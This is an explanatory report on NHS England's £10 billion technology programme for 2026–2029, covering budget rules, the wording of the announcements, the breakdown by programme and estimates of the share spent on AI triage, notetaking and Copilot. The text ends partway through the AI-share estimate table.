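# The £10 billion NHS technology programme behind the July 2026 AI rollout

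## What the programme is and how NHS technology is paid for

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has up to £10 billion to spend on technology, digital services and data systems over three financial years, from April 2026 to March 2029. The government allocated the money in the 2025 Spending Review, in which the Treasury set departments' budgets for several years. On 4 July 2026 NHS England, the national body that runs the health service, published its plans for the money in a press release, *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*. It put AI tools first, mainly software that asks patients about their symptoms and software that writes up consultations. The £10 billion also pays for patient records, cyber security and everyday office computing. The programme covers only England because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own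 health services.

### Who sets the budgets and who buys

The Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, decides how much each department may spend. It also approves individual NHS capital schemes above £300 million, according to NHS England's *Capital guidance 2026/27 to 2029/30*. In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the chancellor, John Healey, announced a review of NHS productivity and AI (Pye, 2026, *Budget 2026*).

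The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), the ministry responsible for the NHS in England, answers to Parliament for the health budget and passes most of it on through a yearly legal instrument. DHSC's *2026 to 2027 financial directions to NHS England* (2026) cap the total that NHS England, local boards and hospitals may use in the current year. Some capital for technology programmes starts the year in DHSC's own budget and moves to NHS England later, so NHS England's opening capital budget understates what it will have available. Ministers also choose among projects. James Murray, the health secretary, said he had chosen to prioritise the technologies in the July announcement.

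NHS England runs the digital systems that the whole service shares. It describes itself in *Digital transformation* as responsible for designing and operating national data infrastructure and digital systems. It took on this job in February 2023, when it merged with NHS Digital, the former national technology body. The systems include the NHS App, the Spine (which connects NHS computer systems across the country) and the national database of patients' NHS numbers and contact details.

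Trusts, the NHS organisations that run hospitals and mental health, community or ambulance services, have their own budgets and buy much of their own technology. For 2026/27 NHS England set aside about £3.7 billion of core capital for them. It divides this using a formula based 85% on the depreciation of a trust's existing assets and 15% on the condition of its buildings and plant. Trusts pay for routine IT replacement from the same allocation as routine maintenance.

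General practices get their technology funding through a different route. Integrated care boards (ICBs), the local bodies that plan and fund NHS care in their area, receive £122 million of capital a year for primary care, including GP computing and improvements to premises. That sum is a minimum. Trusts may agree to pass capital to primary care, but ICBs may not pass this money to trusts.

The split between national and local buyers affects how quickly each AI tool can spread. NHS England operates the NHS App, so it can add a symptom checker for every user. It has no such control over notetaking software, which has to work with the record system each trust has already bought. NHS England promised to "support a national rollout" of notetaking. Its examples are all trusts running their own programmes: four in south-west London, plus Alder Hey Children's and Manchester University, which are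 together extending theirs to more than 3,000 clinicians.

A Health Bill now before Parliament would abolish NHS England and give its digital and data functions to the health secretary, who would exercise them through a restructured Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC). In its fact sheet on those functions, *Health Bill* (2026), DHSC undertakes to keep the NHS App and other live systems running without disruption, with NHS England's staff and infrastructure moving into the department. NHS England must currently report each year on how effectively it has carried out its data functions and periodically assess the quality of the data it collects. The bill does not place either duty on the health secretary. On annual reporting, DHSC argues that Parliament can question a minister directly and that the minister can cover the subject in the department's annual report.

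Local buyers would keep their role under the bill. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill abolishing NHS England equality impact assessment* describes the aim as creating a new national centre without changing the basic relationship between the bodies that commission care and those that provide it. The health secretary would take over allocating money to integrated care boards. The bill was still in the House of Lords on 26 November 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026) page. If it passes on the government's terms, the department will inherit a programme that NHS England announced.

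### Capital, revenue and rented software

Government accounts separate capital spending from revenue spending. Capital pays for things that last for years, such as buildings, scanners, servers and software that the NHS owns. Revenue, also called day-to-day or resource spending, pays for running costs such as salaries, medicines, electricity and service contracts. The £10 billion contains both. The Department of Health and Social Care's *10 Year Capital Plan for Health and Social Care* (2026) sets out more than £6 billion of revenue for technology and over £4.4 billion of capital.

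When a health service is short of cash, taking money from the capital budget is tempting because a hospital can delay a new computer system more easily than it can delay paying staff. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, the NHS moved £4.3 billion out of capital between 2014/15 and 2018/19 to cover deficits in day-to-day spending. The government's current fiscal rules forbid such transfers. This protects long-term investment, but it also makes it harder to help a project that has plenty of capital and too little day-to-day (revenue) funding.

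Technology runs into this problem more than most things because of how suppliers now sell it. A trust makes a capital purchase when it buys a records system outright, with the machines to run it. But a yearly fee for notetaking software on the supplier's own computers ordinarily counts as revenue, because the trust has nothing to keep when the contract ends. Training also leaves no asset that an accountant can record, although a tool will save clinicians little time if they have not learned to use it. Some rentals do count as capital, because trusts' capital allocations also have to cover leases under IFRS 16, an accounting standard that treats most longer leases of physical things, such as buildings and machines, as assets.

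NHS England and the ICBs also have a limit on their own office costs. The Department of Health and Social Care counts IT, computer maintenance and training for administrative work as administration, and caps the total at about £2.4 billion of revenue in 2026/27. The cap does not apply to trusts.

The 2025 Spending Review fixed NHS capital budgets for four years, to 2029/30, but revenue budgets for only three, to 2028/29. A hospital that signs a five-year software subscription this year therefore commits to payments in years that have no revenue budget yet. NHS England requires digital proposals to take account of both capital and revenue effects. It is also working with the Treasury on ways of managing spending that better reflect modern digital delivery, according to its August 2026 transparency page, *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology*.

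### What the money buys

The July announcement and the August transparency page cover a long list of tools and systems. The main ones are:

- AI triage is software in the NHS App that asks about symptoms, adapts its questions to the answers, and directs the patient to a service or to self-care, or else gives clinicians the information they need to set priorities.
- AI notetaking, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology (AVT), listens to a consultation and drafts the transcript and the clinical summary.
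- Microsoft Copilot is a general office assistant that helps staff draft documents and analyse data, and more than 500,000 of them are getting access.
- The NHS App is the national app through which patients deal with the health service, and it will gain functions such as requesting a follow-up appointment after treatment.
- NHS Online is a virtual hospital service that lets patients see specialists from anywhere in England by online appointment.
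- The Single Patient Record is a planned national record that will join up each patient's information from all NHS services.
- The Federated Data Platform is national software that links operational data such as waiting lists, beds and the use of operating theatres.
- Cyber security covers national defences for NHS and DHSC systems, which should let trusts switch off some local ones.
- Basic infrastructure includes Microsoft services, the automation of routine processes, the merging of back-office IT and the online service for registering with a GP.

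Only the first three are themselves AI products, though others will contain some AI. For instance, DHSC is using the Federated Data Platform to pilot AI. Notetaking depends heavily on an older system, the electronic patient record (EPR), in which a trust keeps its patients' notes. NHS England will favour notetaking tools built into the EPR over standalone ones, according to Digital Health's *NHS backs rollout of integrated AVT as part of £10bn tech funding*. A trust's choice of notetaker may therefore depend on which EPR supplier it chose years ago.

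### How large the sum is

The £10 billion programme is a small part of NHS spending. Spread evenly over three years, it comes to about £3.3 billion a year, or 1.6% of the £205.2 billion day-to-day limit that the Department of Health and Social Care set for NHS England, ICBs and trusts for 2026/27. (The department's directions also contain a higher revenue total, £215.4 billion, which includes accounting items such as depreciation and provisions.) The programme's £10 billion includes capital, which the £205.2 billion limit excludes. Adding the year's £5.0 billion capital limit to the £205.2 billion still gives 1.6%.

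Using all three years changes little. North East and North Cumbria ICB's *2025 Spending Review summary* lists NHS England's planned revenue budgets as £204.9 billion, £215.4 billion and £226.1 billion. These total £646.4 billion, and £10 billion is 1.5% of that.

Technology makes up a larger share of the capital budget. NHS England puts ringfenced national funding for technology and productivity at around £1 billion a year, within a capital settlement of over £44 billion across four years, or roughly 9% of NHS capital. The overall share is lower, at 1.6%, as one would expect in a service whose biggest cost is its staff.

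Only part of the £10 billion is additional money. The health minister Karin Smyth (2025), in *Health Services*, a written answer to Parliament, called it a rise of nearly 50% on current investment. If the two figures cover the same kinds of spending over the same length of time, around two-thirds of the sum continues spending at the existing rate. Trusts also buy laptops and servers from their own capital allocations, which exclude nationally funded technology projects, so this spending is on top of the £10 billion.

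### What the official record answers

In December 2025, Smyth told Parliament in *Department of Health and Social Care: Departmental Expenditure Limits* that the programme would receive up to £10 billion of combined revenue and capital by 2028/29. The transparency page breaks down the expected benefits by programme. UK Parliament's *NHS: Digital Technology* (2026), a written answer of 16 July 2026, breaks down £4.5 billion of capital by programme, but it covers four years, while the £10 billion covers three.

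The capital breakdown has no line for AI and leaves out revenue spending, which would normally cover subscriptions to AI tools. Any estimate of their cost has to start from the programme descriptions, which combine AI with other work. The Frontline Productivity programme, for example, pays for AI notetaking, process redesign and the repair of security weaknesses. NHS England announced Copilot alongside the £10 billion without stating that the £10 billion pays for it, although the "Microsoft capabilities" listed under core infrastructure make that likely.

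It is also unclear how much trusts will have to add from their own budgets and how the public total relates to the government's internal plans. In March 2026 the trade press reported on an unpublished delivery plan, which Digital Health's *DHSC and NHSE internal plan pledges £7.4bn digital investment* (2026) described as provisional. The plan spread £7.4 billion over seven programmes between then and 2030, which was less money over a longer period than NHS England announced four months later.

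## When and by whom the £10 billion was announced

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced the £10 billion in the House of Commons on 11 June 2025, when she presented the Spending Review. In the public services chapter of *Spending Review 2025* (2025), HM Treasury undertook to "invest up to £10 billion in NHS technology and digital transformation by 2028-29", which it called "an almost 50% increase from 2025-26". It repeated both figures in the pages on the health department's budget, where it described the £10 billion as a "total" investment.

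In *Spending Review 2025 speech*, Reeves (2025) told MPs "we are investing £10bn", without saying "up to" or giving an end date. The government's news story of the same day, *Chancellor announces record investment to rebuild National Health Service*, included "up to".

Two health ministers gave the figure differently on 12 June. Wes Streeting, then health secretary, spoke to NHS managers in Manchester. The published text of his speech, *Our vision for a new model of NHS care* (2025), gives "£10 billion" and "a 50% increase in the NHS technology budget", without the earlier qualifiers "up to" and "almost". In the Commons, Karin Smyth kept to "up to £10 billion in technology and transformation", according to *Spending Review* (2025) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

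Smyth used the cautious form again on 18 July 2025, in reply to an MP who had asked what the digital changes in the government's new 10 Year Health Plan would cost. She gave the size of the budget, "an allocation of up to £10 billion", but no estimate of the cost. The £10 billion is therefore what the Treasury agreed to provide, and it is not clear from her answer whether that is enough to pay for the plan.

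On 4 July 2026, the eve of the health service's 78th anniversary, NHS England set out how it would use the money. *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* gives the sum as "£10 billion of funding over the next three years". Sir Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, promised a "major overhaul of tech". James Murray, who had become health secretary in May, linked "this investment" to the anniversary and said he was backing the innovations that would give "the biggest bang for our buck". Six weeks later, NHS England's *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* again described the sum as "up to" £10 billion.

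| Date | Source | Amount | Period | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | HM Treasury | up to £10 billion | by 2028-29 | almost 50% from 2025-26 |
| 11 June 2025 | Reeves | £10 billion | not given | almost 50% |
| 12 June 2025 | Streeting | £10 billion | not given | 50% |
| 18 July 2025 | Smyth | up to £10 billion | not given | nearly 50% |
| December 2025 | Smyth | up to £10 billion, revenue and capital combined | by 2028/29 | not given |
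| 4 July 2026 | NHS England | £10 billion | over the next three years | not given |
| 18 August 2026 | *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* | up to £10 billion | not given | not given |

Ministers and officials mostly left out "up to" before "£10 billion" when addressing an audience or the press, but kept it in answers to Parliament and in published data. Both descriptions of the period fit the programme's three financial years, although a quarter of the first year had already passed when NHS England wrote "the next three years".

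### What "up to" leaves open

"Up to" makes £10 billion a ceiling. The NHS could spend £9 billion and the government would still have kept its word.

Streeting told the Manchester audience that the technology budget "won't be raided thanks to Rachel's fiscal rules". But the rules protect only capital, and most of the programme is day-to-day spending. If the NHS needed cash for salaries, it could cut spending on software subscriptions or training without breaking any fiscal rule.

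That part of the budget faces many competing claims. HM Treasury told departments that if public sector pay awards were higher than planned, they would have to find savings or raise productivity rather than draw on its reserve. In June 2025 the King's Fund, a health think tank, listed other likely pressures in *What does the Comprehensive Spending Review 2025 mean for the NHS* (2025), including redundancy payments from the merger of NHS England into the department and higher prices for branded medicines. It also noted that earlier governments had cut technology spending when they needed savings. Sir Ciarán Devane, chief executive of the NHS Alliance, which lobbies for NHS organisations, gave a similar warning about capital after the July 2026 announcement, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients* (2026).

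Funding for the last year, 2028-29, is also less settled than for the first two. The Treasury will review that year's budgets at the next Spending Review, in 2027, and could confirm, raise or cut the technology money.

### A total or a yearly sum

The June 2025 wording, "up to £10 billion by 2028-29", could mean £10 billion in total or a budget that rises to £10 billion a year. Paulette Hamilton, a Labour MP, opened a Commons debate on the department's budget on 24 June 2025. She said the increase of nearly 50% would mean that technology funding "reaches up to £10 billion by 2028-29" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Most listeners would take that to mean £10 billion a year.

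The £10 billion is very unlikely to be a yearly figure. If £10 billion a year were 50% more than the 2025-26 budget, that budget would have been about £6.7 billion. But Reeves had promised "more than £2bn" for NHS technology in the October 2024 Budget, which set spending for 2025-26, according to Digital Health's *Government to invest up to £10bn* (2025). The department would have had to spend over three times what she announced.

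The King's Fund interpreted the £10 billion as a total over three years, probably a mix of capital and day-to-day spending. Smyth confirmed the mix in a December 2025 answer, and NHS England's phrase "over the next three years" can only describe a total.

### What the "almost 50%" is measured from

The Treasury gave no starting figure for the increase. Its footnote to the claim reads, in full, "Department of Health and Social Care estimate". The King's Fund found almost no public information about what the official "NHS technology budget" contained or how it had changed, and concluded that the promise was hard to judge. In the think tank's own blog, technology funding "almost doubles" in the summary but rises by almost 50% in the text.

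It is possible to work backwards from the total, but the answer depends on what grew by 50%.

One possibility is that average spending over the three years is 50% higher than in 2025-26. The average is £3.33 billion, so the 2025-26 budget would be £3.33 billion ÷ 1.5, or about £2.2 billion. Three more years at that level would have cost £6.7 billion, leaving £3.3 billion of new money.

Suppose that spending rises in equal steps and is 50% higher only in the final year. The three years then cost about 1.17, 1.33 and 1.5 times the 2025-26 budget, or 4 times that budget in total. Since the total is £10 billion, the 2025-26 budget is £2.5 billion. Three years at that level would have cost £7.5 billion, so the additional money is £2.5 billion.

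Both starting budgets fit the "more than £2bn" pledged in October 2024, so that figure does not show which calculation is right. Between two-thirds and three-quarters of the £10 billion would maintain spending at its 2025-26 rate. The remaining £2.5 billion to £3.3 billion over three years would be additional money. This is an upper estimate, because the increase is "almost" 50% and the total is "up to" £10 billion.

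NHS England spends about £1 billion a year centrally to operate, support and upgrade national systems such as the NHS App, according to a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Services*. If all of that comes out of the £10 billion, it will use up around £3 billion over the period, but ministers have not said whether it does. They said in the July 2026 answer (UK Parliament, 2026) that the technology capital goes to both "programmes and live services", so at least part of the money supports systems already in use.

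The Treasury also did not say whether the 50% allows for inflation. The same document gives both real-terms and cash increases for yearly NHS day-to-day spending (£29 billion and £53 billion) and yearly health capital (£2.3 billion and £4 billion), but not for technology. The £10 billion is presumably a cash sum, like the budgets around it.

The difference between the cash and real increases is modest. The Treasury counted a rise in health capital from £13.6 billion in 2025-26 to £14.6 billion in 2029-30 as zero real growth, so it must have assumed inflation of about 1.8% a year. At that rate, a 50% cash increase by 2028-29 would be worth about 42% after inflation. If prices rise faster than the Treasury expected in 2025, the real increase will be smaller.

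In her July 2025 answer, Smyth followed the "nearly 50% uplift" with "a 3% real terms uplift overall". The 3% figure is almost certainly the growth of the NHS's whole day-to-day budget, for which the Treasury published an average of 3.0% a year above inflation. It cannot sensibly describe technology spending, since a 50% cash increase over three years would be far larger than 3% even after inflation.

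The £10 billion does not come on top of the wider increases that Reeves announced that day. The Treasury presented it as funded from the health department's settlement. DHSC's *Estimates Day Debate* (2025), a letter to Hamilton after the Commons debate, lists "new technology" among the things that the £2.3 billion real rise in yearly capital will fund. Digital Health described the £10 billion as part of the £29 billion increase in day-to-day spending, but that can be true only of its revenue portion. Adding the three figures together would therefore count some of the same money twice.

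### Earlier pledges

In March 2024 Reeves's Conservative predecessor as chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, pledged £3.4 billion for NHS technology over three years from 2025-26. Labour won the general election four months later and set new budgets. The period of the £10 billion includes the last two years of Hunt's pledge, 2026-27 and 2027-28.

The Treasury did not mention Hunt's pledge in either passage on the £10 billion, and Smyth did not reconcile the two sums in her answers. The new budgets most likely replaced his. Because the Treasury called £10 billion the total investment, any of his projects that survived into 2026-27 would probably draw on it, and adding his £3.4 billion to the £10 billion would be a mistake. It is unclear how much of his plan survived. On either calculation above, the additional money in the £10 billion is no more than Hunt had promised, although he was counting from an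 earlier year.

Reeves's October 2024 pledge funded 2025-26, the year before the £10 billion begins, and is probably most or all of the baseline for the 50%. Her £3.25 billion Transformation Fund of March 2025 is separate from both and covers public services in general, including children's social care and the asylum system.

Digital Health's report on the Spending Review cited an analysis, commissioned by the research charity the Health Foundation, that put the cost of digitising health and care services at £21 billion over five years. That estimate averages £4.2 billion a year, compared with £3.3 billion a year for the programme, but it also includes social care.

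### Whether any of the money was new in July 2026

The government had already allocated the £10 billion when NHS England published its plans. NHS England's press release describes the funding as "allocated by the government last year". In *Our response to the government's announcement of investment in NHS technology*, Pritesh Mistry, a fellow at The King's Fund, welcomed "much-needed clarity" about how the NHS would invest the sum from the 2025 Spending Review. NHS England added a list of uses and some dates, such as April 2028 for offering AI triage to every user of the NHS App.

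NHS England's August 2026 transparency page refers to investment "confirmed at the Spending Review 2026", but "2026" is almost certainly a slip for 2025. The government now holds spending reviews every two years, and HM Treasury gave 2027 as the date of the next one. If there had been a review in 2026, ministers might have approved the money again or changed the amount.

According to the same page, the government announced the investment as part of its 10 Year Health Plan. This is also slightly inaccurate, as Smyth told Parliament that the government had confirmed the allocation before it published the plan.

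Between the two announcements, the Autumn Budget of 2025 provided £300 million of additional capital for NHS technology, which Smyth described as building on the £10 billion. NHS England still gave the total as £10 billion in July 2026, so that figure may exclude the £300 million or may include it and be rounded. Pye reported that in the October 2026 Budget, John Healey announced £140 million of investment in British AI companies that the NHS will use. Healey did not present this as an increase in the NHS technology budget.

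### From a technology budget to an AI announcement

The stated purpose of the £10 billion changed more than the amount did. When the Treasury explained the funding in 2025, it named the NHS App, which would become the "digital front door" to the service, and a single patient record. It did not mention AI in either passage. Elsewhere in the same document, however, it listed the patient record under "harnessing the power of AI", so it was already classing ordinary digital projects as AI when it allocated the money.

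A year later, NHS England opened its announcement with "a major rollout of new artificial intelligence (AI) tools" and mentioned the £10 billion in the third paragraph. It accurately described the money as being for "technology, digital and data systems", but a hurried reader could still take the sum as the price of the AI tools.

Press reports described the £10 billion differently. The Next Web's headline called the programme a "£10bn tech overhaul". The trade magazine Healthcare Management's headline, *AI triage and ambient voice technology among £10bn NHS innovations*, correctly presents the AI tools as part of a larger programme, but calls everything in it "innovations", including cyber security and office IT. The headline of Global Government Forum's *UK National Health Service to use AI for faster care delivery* (2026) also places AI within a £10 billion programme. However, the article's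 text describes an "AI rollout, which is supported by £10bn", and attributes to that rollout the whole £41 billion of benefits that NHS England expects from its technology plans. It lists the Single Patient Record and better cyber security as parts of the same rollout.

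## How the money is divided and how much goes to AI

Neither NHS England nor DHSC has published how much of the £10 billion will go to AI. The fullest breakdown, in the unpublished delivery plan of March 2026, gives a sum for only one AI tool, notetaking software, which gets £200 million in the first year, or 2% of the £10 billion. Adding rough estimates for AI triage, Microsoft Copilot and later years of notetaking brings the share to about a tenth, but that share depends heavily on which products count as AI.

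### What ministers have told Parliament

In June 2025, a week after the Spending Review, Lord Taylor of Warwick asked whether the government had allocated money to AI in the NHS, particularly for diagnosis, and what share of NHS funding this was. Baroness Merron, a health minister, replied on 1 July that some money had gone to AI diagnostics but that "the full proportion of allocated NHS funding is not held", according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Diagnosis* (2025). In a written answer, "not held" normally means the department does not have the figure.

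The government has also given no figures when asked about particular uses of AI. In January 2026 the health minister Zubir Ahmed told an MP that the Department of Health and Social Care had not estimated the cost of continuously monitoring AI triage, because planning for the Spending Review period was still under way (UK Parliament). In March another minister, Stephen Kinnock, answered a question about funding for AI in radiotherapy, where software can outline the area to treat. He gave no sum and said that local systems "are able to spend money" on such products (Department of Health and Social Care, *Radiotherapy*, 2026). When an MP asked again how much the department had allocated, it replied that it could not answer within the usual time.

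Two ministers have each confirmed that the programme includes one of the two main AI tools, but neither gave an amount. In the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Services and Social Services* (2026), an answer dated 1 June, Preet Kaur Gill, the minister for innovation, included AI triage among the uses of the £10 billion. James Murray, the health secretary, told the Commons in July that the £10 billion "includes ambient voice technology", according to Westminster Brief.

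NHS England may be unable to give a full figure for AI spending yet, because local organisations will make many of the choices. Slides shown to technology companies in December 2025, and later leaked on LinkedIn, describe Frontline Productivity, one of the largest programmes. Trusts and local systems will choose from a catalogue of eligible items according to local need (Digital Health News, *Details of NHS digital productivity programme leaked online*). The catalogue includes AI notetaking and AI add-ons for patient record systems, but also digital medicines systems and support for charities. A region that spends its share on medicines systems will buy much less AI than one that spends it on notetaking. In April 2026 Smyth told Parliament that regions and local systems would settle the allocations "in due course" (Parallel Parliament).

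The review of NHS productivity and AI announced in the October 2026 Budget could produce an official estimate of AI's cost. Pye reported that Healey presented the review as part of a "digital overhaul" of government intended to reduce spending, and it would be hard to judge how much AI saves without that figure.

### The seven programmes

The March 2026 plan, which the Treasury had not yet approved, divided £7.4 billion among the seven programmes below. The research firm Future Health Intelligence saw the plan and presented its main figures in a webinar, which Digital Health reported. The table's last column comes from the July 2026 written answer in which ministers broke down technology capital for the four years to 2029/30.

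| Programme | March 2026 plan | Share of £7.4bn | Capital, July 2026 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline Productivity | £2.5bn | 34% | £801m |
| Patient-facing services | up to £2.5bn | up to 34% | £1,015m |
| Transforming and Connecting Care | £1.1bn | 15% | £440m |
| Core Infrastructure | £617m | 8% | £337m |
| Cyber Improvement | £279m | 4% | £36m |
| One Digital | £148m | 2% | £2m |
| Establishing Operational Excellence | £138m | 2% | £65m |
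| Total of the lines above | £7.28bn | 98% | £2,696m |

The seven sums fall about £120 million short of £7.4 billion. Rounding in the three largest could account for all of that.

Frontline Productivity gives money to trusts and other providers of care. It replaces Frontline Digitisation, which helped trusts buy EPRs, and NHS England has included AI notetaking in it. The programme also pays for faster connections, cloud hosting and systems that track a medicine electronically from the prescription to the patient. Mackey and Jones (2026), the heads of NHS England and DHSC, told the Commons Public Accounts Committee in a letter that about £300 million, or 12% of the March total, will help providers replace outdated equipment and systems. The £200 million for notetaking is 8% of the programme's four-year budget, but about a third of the first year's budget if spending is even from year to year.

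The patient-facing programme pays for the NHS App and much else. Ministers have called it Transforming the Patient Experience, and NHS England calls it Transforming People-Facing Services. NHS England's *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS’s technology* divides the programme's work into five themes, and AI triage fits the one called "Access, Triage and Navigation". The other four consist mostly of ordinary software, such as booking systems for screening appointments, online health checks, electronic referrals and a service that confirms a patient's identity. The triage theme also includes letting patients refer themselves to cancer or mental health services, which does not require AI.

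Transforming and Connecting Care will build the Single Patient Record and a national record of genetic information. NHS England does not name any AI product in its description of this programme. Core Infrastructure covers Microsoft services, cloud computing, automation of routine processes and a single staff login. Cyber Improvement pays for national defences against hackers and includes some AI to help analysts watch for threats.

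Establishing Operational Excellence, the programme that NHS England describes most explicitly in terms of AI, is also the smallest, at £138 million. It will use "AI and automation" to speed up diagnosis, manage the flow of patients and support clinical decisions. Not all of the money is for AI, because the programme also replaces old data platforms and digitises the reporting that the Mental Health Act requires.

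One Digital's purpose is the least clear. NHS England left it off the August 2026 list of programmes, and Digital Health reported its budget without saying what the programme does. Only £2 million of the budget is capital, so it probably pays for staff, services or contracts and very little equipment.

### From £7.4 billion to £10 billion

No official source reconciles the March plan with the £10 billion. The plan runs to 2030 and the £10 billion to March 2029, so the £2.6 billion difference is only a starting point for reconciling the two.

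Most of the gap probably consists of spending that the seven programmes leave out. In the July answer, UK Parliament records four lines of capital with no counterpart in the March list:

- Live services, the national systems already in use, receive £1,059 million.
- Digital Diagnostics Capability receives £339 million.
- The Federated Data Platform receives £204 million.
- The Health Data Research Service, which will give researchers access to NHS data, receives £169 million.

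These come to £1.77 billion, or 40% of all the technology capital.

The rest of the gap is probably revenue. The Department of Health and Social Care expects to spend over £4.4 billion of capital and more than £6 billion of revenue on technology in the Spending Review period. If the March totals still held in July, the seven programmes had about £4.7 billion of revenue (£7.4 billion minus their £2.7 billion of capital). That leaves at least £1.3 billion of revenue outside the seven programmes, and adding the £1.77 billion of capital brings the total to about £3.1 billion.

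On this reckoning the full total is £10.5 billion, slightly above the announced sum. Capital budgets run a year longer than revenue budgets, so DHSC's two figures appear to include a year of capital, 2029/30, that falls after the £10 billion ends. Subtracting a quarter of the capital leaves about £9.4 billion. Since revenue is "more than" £6 billion, the three-year total could easily be close to £10 billion. The March plan and the July announcement can therefore describe the same settlement, even though one sum is much smaller than the other.

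Much of the revenue outside the seven programmes probably keeps existing systems running. NHS England spends about £1 billion a year on these systems, of which an average of £265 million is capital for live services. The remaining £735 million or so would be revenue, or about £2.2 billion over three years, which is more than the £1.3 billion left over in the calculation above. Either DHSC's "more than £6 billion" is well above £6 billion, or some running costs are paid from the seven programmes' funding or another budget.

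The plan may also have changed after March. In April, Smyth told Parliament that NHS England would invest about £2 billion through Frontline Productivity, compared with £2.5 billion in the plan. She was describing money invested "with care provider organisations", so the other £500 million may be for national work to support them. It may instead have been cut, but ministers have not said.

NHS England says "the bulk" of the investment belongs to its national technology portfolio and implies that the rest is in separate investments. Its August list of that portfolio has seven entries, like the March plan, but includes the Federated Data Platform in place of One Digital. The platform cannot have been part of Establishing Operational Excellence in March, because its capital funding alone exceeds that programme's entire budget. It may have had its own budget outside the plan, or a share of the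 budget for one of the larger programmes.

### Two intended changes in how the NHS spends

The plan aimed to change where the money goes and what it buys. Jon Hoeksma, chief executive of Future Health Intelligence, called the two changes "dramatic pivots" and expected them to take time.

The first would direct half of Frontline Productivity, or £1.25 billion, to community services such as district nursing and clinics outside hospital. According to Hoeksma, 95% of national technology investment had until then gone to acute hospitals, which treat emergencies and perform operations. At that rate, community services would have received at most £125 million of Frontline Productivity, so the plan implies at least a tenfold increase.

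This does not fit easily with the first stage of the AI rollout. Gill told peers in July that AI notetaking would begin in outpatient clinics (Science and Technology Committee, *Innovation in the NHS*, 2026), and these are mostly in hospitals. If the programme spent £625 million in its first year, a quarter of its total, and divided it equally between hospitals and the community, hospitals would receive £312.5 million. Spending all £200 million for notetaking in hospitals would use almost two-thirds of that. NHS England could avoid this by offering notetaking to community services early or by making the move to community settings gradually.

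The second change would be to spend half of the investment on "change and better outcomes" instead of on buying technology. In practice that means training staff, redesigning how a clinic works and removing the paper process that a new system replaces. Hoeksma did not make clear whether this meant half of Frontline Productivity alone (£1.25 billion) or half of the whole £7.4 billion (£3.7 billion).

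Public documents support the direction of this second change, but not the 50% target. In February 2026 NHS England's board heard that past efforts to turn technology into higher productivity had fallen short, and that this work would need "increased spend on implementation and business change", according to HTN's *NHS England board updates on productivity, league tables reporting, and digital funding*. The board paper also called for managers to take responsibility for the benefits of new systems. The slides reported by Digital Health News described Frontline Productivity as "less capital heavy" than its predecessor.

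The July capital figures are consistent with that description. Capital makes up about 32% of Frontline Productivity, using the March total, so about two-thirds is revenue. But revenue also covers software subscriptions, so the revenue share would rise if a trust replaced a records system it owns with several that it rents, even if it did no more training.

### Who pays for Copilot and chest X-ray AI

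The money for Microsoft Copilot, which 505,000 staff are to receive, most likely comes from the £10 billion, because Core Infrastructure pays for Microsoft services. However, NHS England's July press release lists Copilot after the other plans and introduces it with "also", so a separate Microsoft contract could be funding it. In August, after the Copilot rollout had been announced, the business case for Core Infrastructure was still awaiting final approval.

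Core Infrastructure has about £280 million of revenue funding once its capital is taken off the March total, and subscriptions usually count as revenue spending. For 505,000 people, every £10 on the monthly price of a Copilot licence adds £61 million a year, or £182 million over three years. At about £15 a month, the licences would use up the programme's entire revenue budget, leaving nothing for its other services. If the programme does pay for Copilot, either the NHS has a low price or the budget has grown since March. NHS England did not give a price in its announcement.

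The money for chest X-ray AI probably comes from outside the £10 billion. About half of England's trusts have software that helps radiologists read chest X-rays, and in June 2026 the government announced £20 million to extend it to all of them by 2029. *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, the government's press release, attributes the money to the AI Diagnostic Fund, part of the prime minister's AI Exemplars programme, which promotes AI across public services. The release does not mention the £10 billion.

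The fund also predates the £10 billion programme. In her July 2025 answer, Merron said that £21 million from it was already going towards X-ray and CT scanning software, and that the new investment "builds upon existing funding" for diagnostic technology. A year later, Gill told the Science and Technology Committee that the fund was one of several pots of money because DHSC and the science and technology department share responsibility for the sector.

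It is unclear whether the latest £20 million is part of the £10 billion. The NHS will spend both over the same years, and the Treasury called the £10 billion the total investment in NHS technology. The technology capital budget also has a £339 million line for digital diagnostics, but ministers have not said whether that includes any X-ray software. Either way, the £20 million has little effect on AI's overall share, because it is 0.2% of £10 billion.

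The same press release announced £8.1 million to test six other technologies, including software that analyses heart tracings and CT scans. This money is almost certainly separate from the £10 billion, because it is research funding from the National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) and some of it will be spent in Scotland, which the £10 billion does not cover.

Trusts also buy AI with their own money. Kinnock's answer implies that they can pay for radiotherapy software from their ordinary budgets. Frontline Productivity involves matched funding, in which a local organisation contributes alongside the national programme. The NHS will therefore spend more on AI than AI's share of the £10 billion, however anyone measures that share.

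### Estimating the AI share

The lowest defensible estimate of AI spending counts only the money that a source labels as AI, which is the £200 million for notetaking. That is 2% of £10 billion, or 2.7% of the March plan's £7.4 billion. The estimate is certainly too low, because it leaves out AI triage and covers only one year of notetaking.

The highest figure in the table below includes all the funding for the two largest programmes, because they contain the two main AI tools. That funding totals £5 billion, or 50% of the £10 billion and 68% of the March plan. The figure is too high because it includes pharmacy referrals, medicines systems and the replacement of old computers, which are not AI.

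A more useful estimate needs some assumptions:

- Notetaking continues to receive £200 million a year for three years, a total of £600 million.
- AI triage receives a tenth of the patient-facing programme, or £250 million. This assumes that the five themes receive equal shares and that triage takes half of its theme.
- Copilot costs £10 per person per month for three years, and the £10 billion pays for it.
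- Establishing Operational Excellence and the Federated Data Platform's capital count as AI in full, for anyone who wants to include them.

All four are guesses, and the Copilot price is only a round number. The percentages are also approximate because some of the budgets cover four years, while the £10 billion covers three.

| What counts as AI | Running total | Share of £10bn |
|---|---|---|
| Notetaking, first year only | £200m | 2% |
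| Notetaking for three years | £600m | 6% |
| Adding AI triage | £850m | 9% |
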